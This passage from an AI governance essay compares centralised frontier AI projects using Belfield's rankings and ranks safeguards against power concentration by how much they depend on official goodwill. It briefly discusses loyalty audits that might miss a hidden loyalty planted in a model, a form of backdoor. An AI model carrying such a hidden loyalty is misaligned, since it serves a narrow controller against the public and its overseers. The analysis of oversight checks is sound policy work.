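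Some governments may therefore prefer to develop frontier AI in one secure place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares private companies, a national project, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. The table gives its rankings on four of its seven criteria, where 1 is best.

| | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
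|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Resistance to misuse by those in charge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements. In them, the project that best protects a model from thieves also gives its owners the most opportunity to misuse it. The Manhattan Project hid much of its funding from Congress and even the vice president.

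Belfield thinks an allied partnership would be safer because allies and investors would demand information and could withdraw. Allies would also have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions, and doubts that Asian allies would defy it if it threatened to stop defending them. His plan also ends by absorbing the remaining frontier projects. That would remove the competitors that make joint capture difficult today, so a partnership should leave some of them outside, even if this reduces security somewhat.

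Governments can also spread capability selectively. Giving courts and legislatures the best closed models would add very few potential hackers, while publishing the weights would add many. Waiting several months before releasing the weights is a reasonable compromise, because it gives defenders time to fix the security flaws the new model can find.

### Which designs depend least on goodwill?

The table ranks the designs roughly by how much they would still depend on cooperative officials and executives after adoption, from least to most.

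| Design | Who must adopt it | What it still needs from officials and executives |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A developer, once | Nothing for existing copies, but new models need a willing developer |
| Encryption | Messaging companies and users | The company must not weaken it |
| Interoperability and user-chosen filters | Platforms, probably because a law requires it | Platforms must keep the connections working |
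| AI for courts, legislatures and auditors | Legislatures | The executive must hand over records |
| Protected staff reporting | Legislatures | Employers must obey the law, and someone must be willing to report |
| Allied partnership | Several governments and companies | The leading government must listen to its allies |
| Several suppliers | Purchasing officials | Officials must keep buying from rivals |
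| Loyalty audits | Developers or legislatures | The developer must supply genuine training data |
| Law-following AI | Developers and governments | Developers must train it honestly, and officials must accept refusals |
| Approval by several people | Developers | Executives must appoint people who will object |
| Published rules | Developers | The company must keep its promises |

The designs near the bottom are still worth having, because they can stop a rogue employee or a single ambitious executive and they hardly increase misuse. But they could all fail together. Three independent checks that each missed a hidden loyalty half the time would all miss it only one time in eight, but if the same chief executive controlled all three, the second and third might add almost no protection. A developer with several internal checks would therefore gain more by adding a check that an outsider controls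 than by adding another internal one.

Nearly all these designs need the agreement of the people they would restrain, at least at the start, which is a good reason to adopt them while governments and developers still distrust each other. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon has a reason to want courts and Congress to have good AI, and it may lose that reason once the dispute is settled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI becomes much more capable.
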